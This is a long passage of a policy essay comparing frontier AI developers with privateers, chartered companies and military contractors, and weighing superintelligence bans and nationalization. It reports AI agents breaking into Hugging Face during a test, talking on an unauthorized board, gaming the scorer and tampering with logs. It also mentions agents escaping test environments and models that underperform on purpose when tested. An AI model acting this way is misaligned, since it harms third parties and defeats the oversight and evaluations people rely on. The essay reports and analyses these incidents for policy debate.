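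Governments accepted the 1856 ban on privateering because their rivals agreed to it too, but the ban applied only between states that had joined the Declaration of Paris. When Spain and Chile went to war in 1865, Chile had joined but Spain had not, so Chile could still lawfully commission privateers against Spanish ships. A shared complaint was not enough to make rivals act together. In 1818 the European powers agreed to send a combined fleet against the corsairs of North Africa, who had been attacking European ships for generations. The fleet never sailed, because Britain did not want Russian warships in the Mediterranean.

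The hard part of absorption was keeping the people, as the Crown found with the East India Company's European soldiers. The transferable assets that made a takeover attractive were mostly land, money and stores, which stayed where they were. Licensing depended more on whether the government could do without a particular license holder, as the State Department's renewal of Blackwater's contract shows.

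## Whether frontier AI developers resemble private armed powers

Blackwater's guards carried guns. Anthropic and OpenAI have no soldiers or warships, so the history of private armed force applies to them only if their models give them a comparable kind of power. Written out in steps, the case for applying the precedents is:

1. The most capable AI models give the companies that hold them powers that states reserve for themselves.
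2. Private control of those powers can harm outsiders or draw the company's home state into disputes.
3. A state that can neither command those powers nor deny them to others loses authority it needs.
4. The state should therefore ban private holding, absorb the holders or license them.

The conclusion rules out leaving the private holders alone, which was the most common historical response. It leaves open whether states should prohibit, absorb or license them.

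### Powers that states reserve

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion), the economics writer Noah Smith begins with the state's monopoly on force. A government that a private militia could defeat could not enforce its laws or protect anyone. Smith argues that this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon. Many people in the AI industry expect their models to become as powerful as nuclear weapons, so on this view, a company that insists on full control of such a model is asking to keep the equivalent of a private nuclear bomb.

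In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson considers what would follow if Amodei were right. He argues that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. If AI matters as much, a developer that dictates terms to the military is building "a power base that potentially rivals the U.S. military".

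Both arguments are mostly about the future, and Thompson concedes that current models obviously don't rival the American armed forces. The best present evidence comes from computer security. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software. Intelligence agencies look for such flaws to break into foreign networks. By January 2026 the Pentagon was using other Anthropic models under terms that permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

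However, states have never reserved for themselves the ability to find software flaws. Security firms do it for paying clients, and the law forbids only breaking into a network without its owner's permission. Similarly, merchant ships could lawfully carry guns for centuries and needed a commission only to capture other ships as prizes. Anthropic might then be comparable only to an armed merchant ship that has attacked nobody.

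The reply to this is that models can search for serious software flaws on a much larger scale. Finding them used to require rare experts, but a model can search as often as its owner can pay for the computing. The premise that developers resemble private armed powers is therefore fairly strong for breaking into computers, though it is still a forecast for most of what armies do.

### Harm to outsiders

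In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

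About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later joined the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defense university (UNDEF). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout the test in less than four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

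OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder also says that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major developers.

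Here a private company's system injured a third party, which is the kind of harm the premise describes, but the cause was different. Privateers robbed neutral ships for their cargo, and a bond worked by making robbery expensive. OpenAI gained nothing from the break-in and lost control of its own agents. A government laboratory running the same test could have had the same accident, so the incident supports inspection and better security much more than public ownership of the agents.

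Ordinary law might also be enough. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Chemical plants also injure outsiders, but their owners aren't compared to private armies. However, damages don't deter a company that could cause more harm than it can pay for, a problem Britain also had with small privateers in the Seven Years' War.

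There is less evidence that AI developers draw their home states into foreign disputes. Hugging Face and OpenAI both have their headquarters in the United States. If the agents had broken into a foreign ministry instead, the United States might have had to answer for damage that a private company had made possible, as Britain did over the *Alabama*.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove its remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data.

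On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

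Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Pentagon officials then had up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

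Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the government had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

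On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. That law concerns the risk that someone might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to deny or disrupt its operation. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains how the judges divided. The majority relied on dictionary definitions, under which "manipulate" can mean to control skillfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. A supplier could therefore be a risk because of what it does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that Congress had different threats in mind.

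On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

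The appeals court's majority nearly adopted the premise about lost authority. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government, Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that commanders can't be certain what they will be able to do with an essential tool if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

But the undisputed facts in Lin's order show how little Anthropic controlled. Its limits existed only in the contract, and it could neither enforce them through the software nor see what the Pentagon did with Claude. It repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, none of which would "hold any veto power" over the department. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Smith quotes at length, agrees that the military probably shouldn't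 accept such terms. Ball thinks the government should have canceled the contract, and that it attacked private property by threatening the company's existence.

The facts so far favor Ball's side of this argument. The Pentagon lost a supplier it liked but could replace, which is much less serious than losing its authority.

Frontier AI developers would resemble private armed powers much more closely if one of them had no close competitors. Ajeya Cotra explains how that could happen in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months could become an enormous difference in capability. No other company's model could then defend against the leader's, so police and soldiers would depend on the leader. Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from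 Claude". The company could also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons.

### One sovereign or several warlords

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion requires a reason to prefer the state, and Thompson doesn't really give one. He sets aside the argument from democracy, though he finds it a good one, and predicts that the people with guns won't tolerate an independent rival, so either Anthropic will accept a subordinate position or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei. States may well behave this way, but that doesn't show that they would be right to.

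The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* argues that a democratic state exists for all its people and answers to them, while a company is set up to sell products and earn returns for its investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that it might be better if AI of human-level generality were built as a government project.

Critics reply that a state with sole control of advanced AI could be more dangerous than several companies. In his January essay, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on abuses inside democracies as well. Surveillance is the clearest example. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a profile of every citizen. While several developers exist, one can refuse and make the dispute public,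 as Anthropic did. If the government owned the only model, officials who objected could resign, but the government could still use it.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the worst any government does to its people is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. Smith gives a modern version of this argument, in which companies that alone control superintelligent AI would make their chief executives a small group of warlords, and elected governments would survive only as "legacy" organizations beneath them. John Locke thought it absurd to accept absolute rule in exchange for safety, and wrote that people who feared polecats and foxes would not make themselves safe by submitting to a lion.

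Hobbes's argument applies to companies that no court can command, but courts can still command today's AI developers. Anthropic, for example, sued, lost one case, won another and asked for a rehearing. Hobbes also assumed that a sovereign needs people to carry out orders, and their ability to refuse has mattered repeatedly. Juries refused to convict the organizers of private invasions from American soil, and thousands of the East India Company's European soldiers refused to serve the Crown on its terms. A government with capable AI agents could need far fewer willing people, so a state monopoly on AI might be harder to resist than the monopoly on force that Hobbes defended.

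Cotra suggests two measures that would avoid concentrating power in either place. Developers would have to sell any model they use internally, so no company could keep an advantage to itself. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company or its chief executive. An outside body would need to verify both. If the state could stop a developer that failed the check, this would be a form of licensing. That suggests the argument's conclusion is less drastic than the talk of bombs and warlords implies.

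### Where AI differs from armed force

Most people use AI models for ordinary work. A business may use a model to write software, and an intelligence agency may use the same model to attack that software. Smith compares AI agents to cars, which the public may own even though a driver can use one as a weapon, because banning them would wreck the economy. Private armed force also had some civilian value because it protected trade, but a government could end privateering without depriving offices and hospitals of a tool, whereas a ban on AI would mostly hurt people who had done no harm.

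A developer is harder to disarm than a pirate because model weights can be copied. When a navy captured a pirate ship, it took the ship's guns out of private hands. A government that obtains a developer's weights must still find and delete every other copy before the developer loses the capability.

Open models are a further difficulty because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The best ones now come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. If the United States banned private frontier developers or took them over, its citizens could still download a foreign model that would have been at the frontier a year earlier.

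Smith and Thompson agree that AI companies must not rival the state, but they disagree about this wider spread of AI. Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets an AI agent to design a virus and order it from a laboratory, and he wants society to treat such agents more like weapons. Thompson expects many people to build powerful models whatever a few responsible companies do. He thinks the best defense against AI will be more AI, so open models are ultimately safer. Chartered companies and military contractors are of little help as precedents here, because they concentrated force in organizations that a government could identify. Preventing an individual like Smith's teenager from doing harm is closer to gun control.

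Unlike privateers, AI developers also don't need a commission that a government could withhold, but they do need a large supply of chips and electricity. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) notes that a state could restrict either, or cut a company off from state-backed cloud computing.

Hegseth's announcement showed how powerful such a measure could be. Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, so barring them from all dealings with Anthropic would have crippled it. Thompson doubted that the law allowed such a broad ban, and Lin later ruled that it did not. A legislature could grant that power, though the power would reach only developers whose suppliers are under the same government's control.

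### Comparisons with the East India Company

Writers who compare technology companies to the East India Company rely on different features of it. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) emphasizes its size and force, saying that in the early nineteenth century it controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The trade figure looks much too high, since most of the world's commerce never touched the Company's routes. The essay concedes that today's companies may lack that economic and military power, but argues that their cultural and political influence is greater. That influence may be real, but a comparison based on it omits the army, which forced Britain to take over the Company instead of letting it close.

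Singh and Reuel emphasize that the Company acted as a government, with its own army, administration and taxes. No AI developer taxes anyone or rules a population. Their paper is more useful on how states and AI companies can strengthen each other as well as compete. Governments offer subsidies and access to chips, for example, and companies supply surveillance systems and military tools. This matches the history of the Company, which paid the Treasury a share of its revenue and later needed a government loan.

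The Company began by trading and ended by governing. *The Invisible Charter*, a workshop paper, argues that AI laboratories could follow a similar path in countries that can't inspect, reproduce or refuse their models, because technical dependence would give the laboratories the power to set rules.

The comparison based on dependence is the most persuasive of the three because it doesn't require AI companies to have soldiers. It is also the hardest to test, since every important supplier creates some dependence. A country that dislikes an AI provider can still switch to another or to an open model, whereas Bengal could not cancel the East India Company's rule, which rested on conquest. The comparison would be much closer if countries could no longer switch.

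The three comparisons also concern different states. *The Invisible Charter* is mainly about countries that import AI, which are closer to the position of Indian rulers than to that of the British government. They could bar a foreign developer or impose conditions on it, but they could not absorb a company whose model weights and staff are in California.

### The eight conditions in late 2026

The conditions drawn from the historical cases give a mixed reading for American AI developers.

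The government has no substitute of its own for private developers' models. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it turned to OpenAI, much as the State Department had replaced Blackwater with Triple Canopy. Research also shifted into companies several years ago. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that by 2022 industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked by Stanford's AI index.

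The government's need for the models is high and probably lasting. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic even after calling it a security risk, and by August the government was discussing using Mythos in sensitive work. Because the government has no substitute, a private-only ban would deprive it of models it wants unless it first built its own laboratory.

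The small number of frontier AI developers favors absorption. Cotra names three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A state could acquire their model weights and data centers, but their researchers could leave, and taking over one company would not affect the other two.

There is little evidence that other governments blame the United States for the conduct of its AI developers. Most of the disputes that have reached court so far are domestic. California has sued OpenAI, for example, and Anthropic has sued the Pentagon. No foreign government has yet made demands on Washington like the *Alabama* claims, in which the United States sought compensation from Britain for damage done by Confederate warships built in British shipyards.

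No agreement binds the United States and China to the same limits on frontier models, so an American ban would be unilateral, unlike the ban on privateering that the European powers adopted together in 1856. Singh and Reuel describe how competition between the two countries gives each government a reason to favor its own developers.

Officials can observe the training of a frontier model much more easily than the finished model's behavior, because training takes large data centers that are hard to hide. OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of unauthorized messages on the company's own systems. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs more easily than license conditions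 on a model's behavior.

The developers have profitable alternatives to military work. Most of Anthropic's business is with private customers, and it risked an agreement worth up to $200 million rather than drop its two restrictions. A dangerous capability may be harder to give up. British shipowners could stop raiding and return to trade, but Anthropic, like the imaginary Calder, may be unable to remove its model's hacking ability and still sell a first-rate programming assistant.

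No crisis has yet made the present arrangement indefensible. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and kept its models and customers. Smith thinks the world will take AI agents seriously as weapons only after someone uses one in a terrible attack, just as few people saw airliners as weapons before 11 September 2001.

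## Bans on dangerous AI capabilities

The Hugging Face break-in helped put a ban on the American political agenda. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar cited it when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose banning superintelligence outright. The sponsors say they are only holding the companies to their promises, and in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalls that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

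### A ban, a pause and a charter

The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause and a form of licensing. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and cover work on advanced systems, defined as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the California threshold, and by outside estimates OpenAI passed it with GPT-4 in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced systems would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

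The condition for ending the pause would give the president a great deal of power. A president hostile to the AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department vacant, and a friendly one could fill them with people who would approve everything.

Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. Dissolving a company usually means selling its assets to pay creditors, and a developer's most valuable asset might be the forbidden model. The department's separate duty to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence would therefore matter more than dissolving the company.

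The sponsors also want the United States to use alliances and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but it is unclear whether the ban would bind the American government. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that under the ban "no person" may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with certain traits. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, so Congress would have to name the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove the doubt.

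The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, is unlikely to pass before it lapses at the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027. Cappelletti gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. Casar thought some Republicans might support it.

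### Which models the definitions cover

The sponsors have defined superintelligence in several ways. On the day of the announcement, Sanders wrote on X of a mind "smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Sanders and Casar's summary was much broader, covering any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be easily modified to do so. In the full text, released on 23 September, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, as Stan reports.

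The second definition, on systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, changed less. The summary gave overthrowing the US government as an example.

The summary's first definition would probably have made some models already on sale illegal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most mental work. If he was right, Astra already "matched" human performance.

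Requiring a system to outperform humans narrows the ban, but how much depends on which humans it is compared with. The best models already write software and do mathematics better than almost everyone, so they may outperform an average adult in most subjects that can be tested on a screen. Whether they outperform the leading specialists would vary by field and could change with every new release.

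A court or agency would also need a list of domains and a rule for weighting them, because a list with forty kinds of programming on it would favor a model that is good at programming. It would have to decide whether to test the model alone or with the software tools and teams of agents that customers use. A low score would still be weak evidence if the model could detect a test and underperform on purpose. Unlike a jury in a criminal trial, a regulator could settle such questions in published rules and revise them. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

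Adding traits other than skill would narrow the definition. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another Senate bill, which covers systems that can also operate on their own for long periods and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. That would exclude a highly capable chatbot that only responds to questions.

Nobody can safely test whether a model meets the second definition by letting it try to disempower humanity, so the Sanders–Casar bill would also ban any system that shows at least one of six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

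Reason argues that this list outlaws the leading models now in use, and the evidence mostly supports it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling is "great", or argue that "automate" means doing all the research without people, which would exclude current models. But the sponsors said in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI".

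Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause smaller, specialized systems. For the general-purpose models that most businesses use, the permanent ban on precursors might be more restrictive than the temporary pause.

### The 2025 statement and the draft treaty

Before the bill, the best-known call for a ban was the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025. It asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because the ban could end once those conditions were met, it was strictly a pause, though possibly a very long one. The statement named no threshold, agency or penalty, which made it easy for people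 who disagreed on other issues to sign. In March 2026, Sanders quoted it in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* to support a bill that would stop data center construction.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty. One of its researchers presented the work in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the safety organization FAR.AI. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit computing, which inspectors can measure, so it would not need to define intelligence.

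The draft treaty would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the California threshold. Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, and a separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of an existing model. The treaty would let people keep using today's models but prevent anyone from training successors in the usual way.

To verify these limits, governments would track chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about half a million dollars' worth in 2025) would have to be housed in a registered, monitored facility. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, so the largest group allowed outside such a facility would need about two years, even running perfectly, to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations. It would pass 10^22 in about a week, however, so the rule on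 reporting smaller runs would depend largely on honesty. The draft adds monitoring of chip production, inspections of suspicious sites, and protection for whistleblowers.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as researchers find ways to train better models with less computing. *Why a research ban?*, a page accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two of MIRI's leaders, concedes that if powerful AI could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, controls would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It notes that a single 2017 paper set off the development of large language models. Because of this risk, MIRI's draft would also ban some research on more efficient methods. That is a much greater intrusion than counting chips, and the Declaration of Paris required no comparable limit on ship design.

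### Chips in place of ports

Governments also gave up less under the 1856 ban on privateering, because they kept their navies. The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that forbids companies to train frontier models but lets government laboratories continue to do so.

A ban on superintelligence is closer to William Marcy's failed amendment, which would have restrained navies as well as privateers. Britain resisted that amendment, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants the strongest states, as well as their companies, to give up a capability.

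Supporters of a superintelligence ban can reply that superintelligence might not obey governments as navies did. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a British supporter who calls it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense institute, argues that scientists have no technical way in sight to control systems more intelligent than people. If they are right, a ban on private development alone would be useless, because the state could not control the superintelligence it had reserved for itself. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe this argument, since a government that expects to control superintelligence will see a ban as giving up a weapon.

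If Lemnitzer is right, closed ports did much to enforce the ban on privateering. Restricting the supply of advanced chips could similarly help enforce limits on AI. A handful of companies design these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. The countries where these companies are based could stop them from supplying anyone who broke the limits.

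Sanders's data-center bill of March 2026 would stop construction and upgrades of large AI data centers until Congress passed safety laws. It would also bar exports of advanced chips to countries without their own laws on AI safety and workers' rights, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) adds that the Energy Department would report on every AI data center each quarter and could inspect them and subpoena records.

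An embargo on advanced chips would take a long time to hurt AI companies, because they already own millions of chips and can use them for years. Privateers were more vulnerable to a port closure, since they had to bring every prize to port. A chip embargo would also do little against stolen copies of finished models. Violations would be harder to detect than they were for port officials, who could examine a captured ship's papers, because a data center training a forbidden model looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

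A lower compute limit stops more of the dangerous work but is harder to enforce by watching for large buildings. A run at the California threshold needs a site too large to hide easily, but a run of 10^25 operations, where the Sanders–Casar pause begins, would take 630 H100s about six months at perfect efficiency. Real chips are less efficient, but even two or three times as many would fit in an ordinary commercial building. This is a good reason to track the chips themselves, as MIRI's draft does.

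Critics conclude that a ban can't work. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the argument that a ban would drive research underground or into less trustworthy states. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites as a precedent American export controls on strong encryption, which made it illegal to send the software abroad but did not stop people from doing so. The comparison fits model weights well, since they can also be sent online, but fits training less well, since it requires a physical data center.

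### Agreement between the United States and China

Chip controls work least well against a country that makes its own chips. China now produces AI chips, though fewer and less advanced ones than Nvidia's. Its position is like that of the United States in 1856, which could have sent out privateers from its own harbors. A lasting ban on superintelligence would therefore need China's consent.

This is the main objection of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticized the AI industry. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The distinction makes sense because American developers are some months ahead of Chinese ones. A pause in the United States would therefore delay the most advanced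 models by roughly the length of that lead, or longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American work. Once Chinese developers caught up, an American ban would delay only American models.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate. That is a good argument against voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the concern about China. To address that concern, the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence.

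The bill came out in the week of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. President Trump had just told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two governments set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents after the summit. In November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

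Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

These talks make an agreement somewhat easier to imagine, but neither government has accepted a limit on training. Even if both promised to keep AI under human control, each could still build the most powerful system it believed it could control. In September, Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest step, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would be useful even without a ban because they would show whether either government could verify one.

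Britain gave up powers over neutral trade to secure the 1856 ban on privateering, and the United States could offer China chips in return for a ban on dangerous AI capabilities. The export rule in Sanders's data-center bill implies such a bargain, because countries that adopted safety laws could keep buying American chips. But the offer will lose value as China's own chips improve. The sales would also give China more of the equipment it would need to break the agreement, a problem Britain did not have when it promised to leave neutral cargoes alone.

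Sanders prefers a later precedent, the nuclear negotiations between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles resembles a superintelligence ban more closely than the Declaration of Paris does, because it bound the two states themselves and let each inspect the other's bases. However, both sides knew what a missile was and could count how many they had destroyed. Copies of a model's weights are much harder to count, and destroying one copy doesn't show whether others remain.

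### Lost benefits and secret programs

A ban that worked would also have drawbacks. Castro (2025) argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. Castro prefers oversight through audits and incident monitoring, arguing that today's systems are powerful tools rather than autonomous threats. The Hugging Face break-in seven months later weakened that premise.

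His point about benefits is harder to answer, because AI is already speeding up work in medicine and materials science. British shipowners had been losing interest in privateering for decades when governments abolished it, whereas AI is becoming more useful every year. Supporters can say that a ban limited to superintelligence would take away nothing that anyone has today. That reply works if the ban covers only superintelligence as Sanders's post on X defines it, a mind smarter than any human, but not if it also covers the listed precursors.

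A universal ban also creates an incentive to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing or holding germ weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons program for about two decades, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A government that secretly kept training AI models would gain even more if the ban had stopped its rivals and shut down the private developers that might have matched it.

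MIRI's draft treaty would be harder to violate secretly than the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention because it includes inspections and tracks chips from the factory. It would also rely on insiders to report violations, and some of the people a secret program would need already favor a ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. But a military laboratory can choose its staff for loyalty and classify all their work, and it will need fewer of them as AI takes over more of the research.

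## Nationalization and joint government projects for AI

A government can try to take charge of the companies that have a dangerous AI capability instead of banning the capability. American politicians, executives and commentators have suggested several ways to do this, and critics have called nearly all of them nationalization. The proposals differ in whether the state would get ownership, command or access. Ownership means holding a company's shares, with their votes and profits. Command means deciding what a developer trains, whom it serves and what it withholds. Access means using the models, which could extend to holding a copy of the weights.

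A government can work closely with an AI developer without owning it. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and adds that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the agency. At the time, the government owned no part of the company, and the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court.

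| Proposal | Ownership | Command | Access | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright takeover | All | The state's | Complete | Some commentators support it |
| Sanders's public stake | Half | Shared, though the state would win most votes | None added | In a Senate committee since June |
| Stakes discussed by Trump and OpenAI | About 5 percent | None on paper | None added | Talks |
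| Defense Production Act | None | One order at a time | Priority for the state's orders | The Pentagon threatened to use it in February but did not |
| Gradual control | None | Grows with each rule and contract | Wide | Under way |

In an outright takeover, all three pass to the state together. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as a sign of contingency planning. The United States has taken over a communications industry before. President Woodrow Wilson put telephone and telegraph lines under the Post Office in 1918 (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, 2026). They returned to private hands in July 1919, so this was a requisition rather than an absorption.

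### Half of every large AI company

Three months before he proposed banning superintelligence, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest AI companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a tax that companies pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares, but these would now represent only half of the company. If the company later issued more shares, even to pay its staff, it would have to give the Treasury the same number.

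The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover Nvidia as well as Anthropic and OpenAI.

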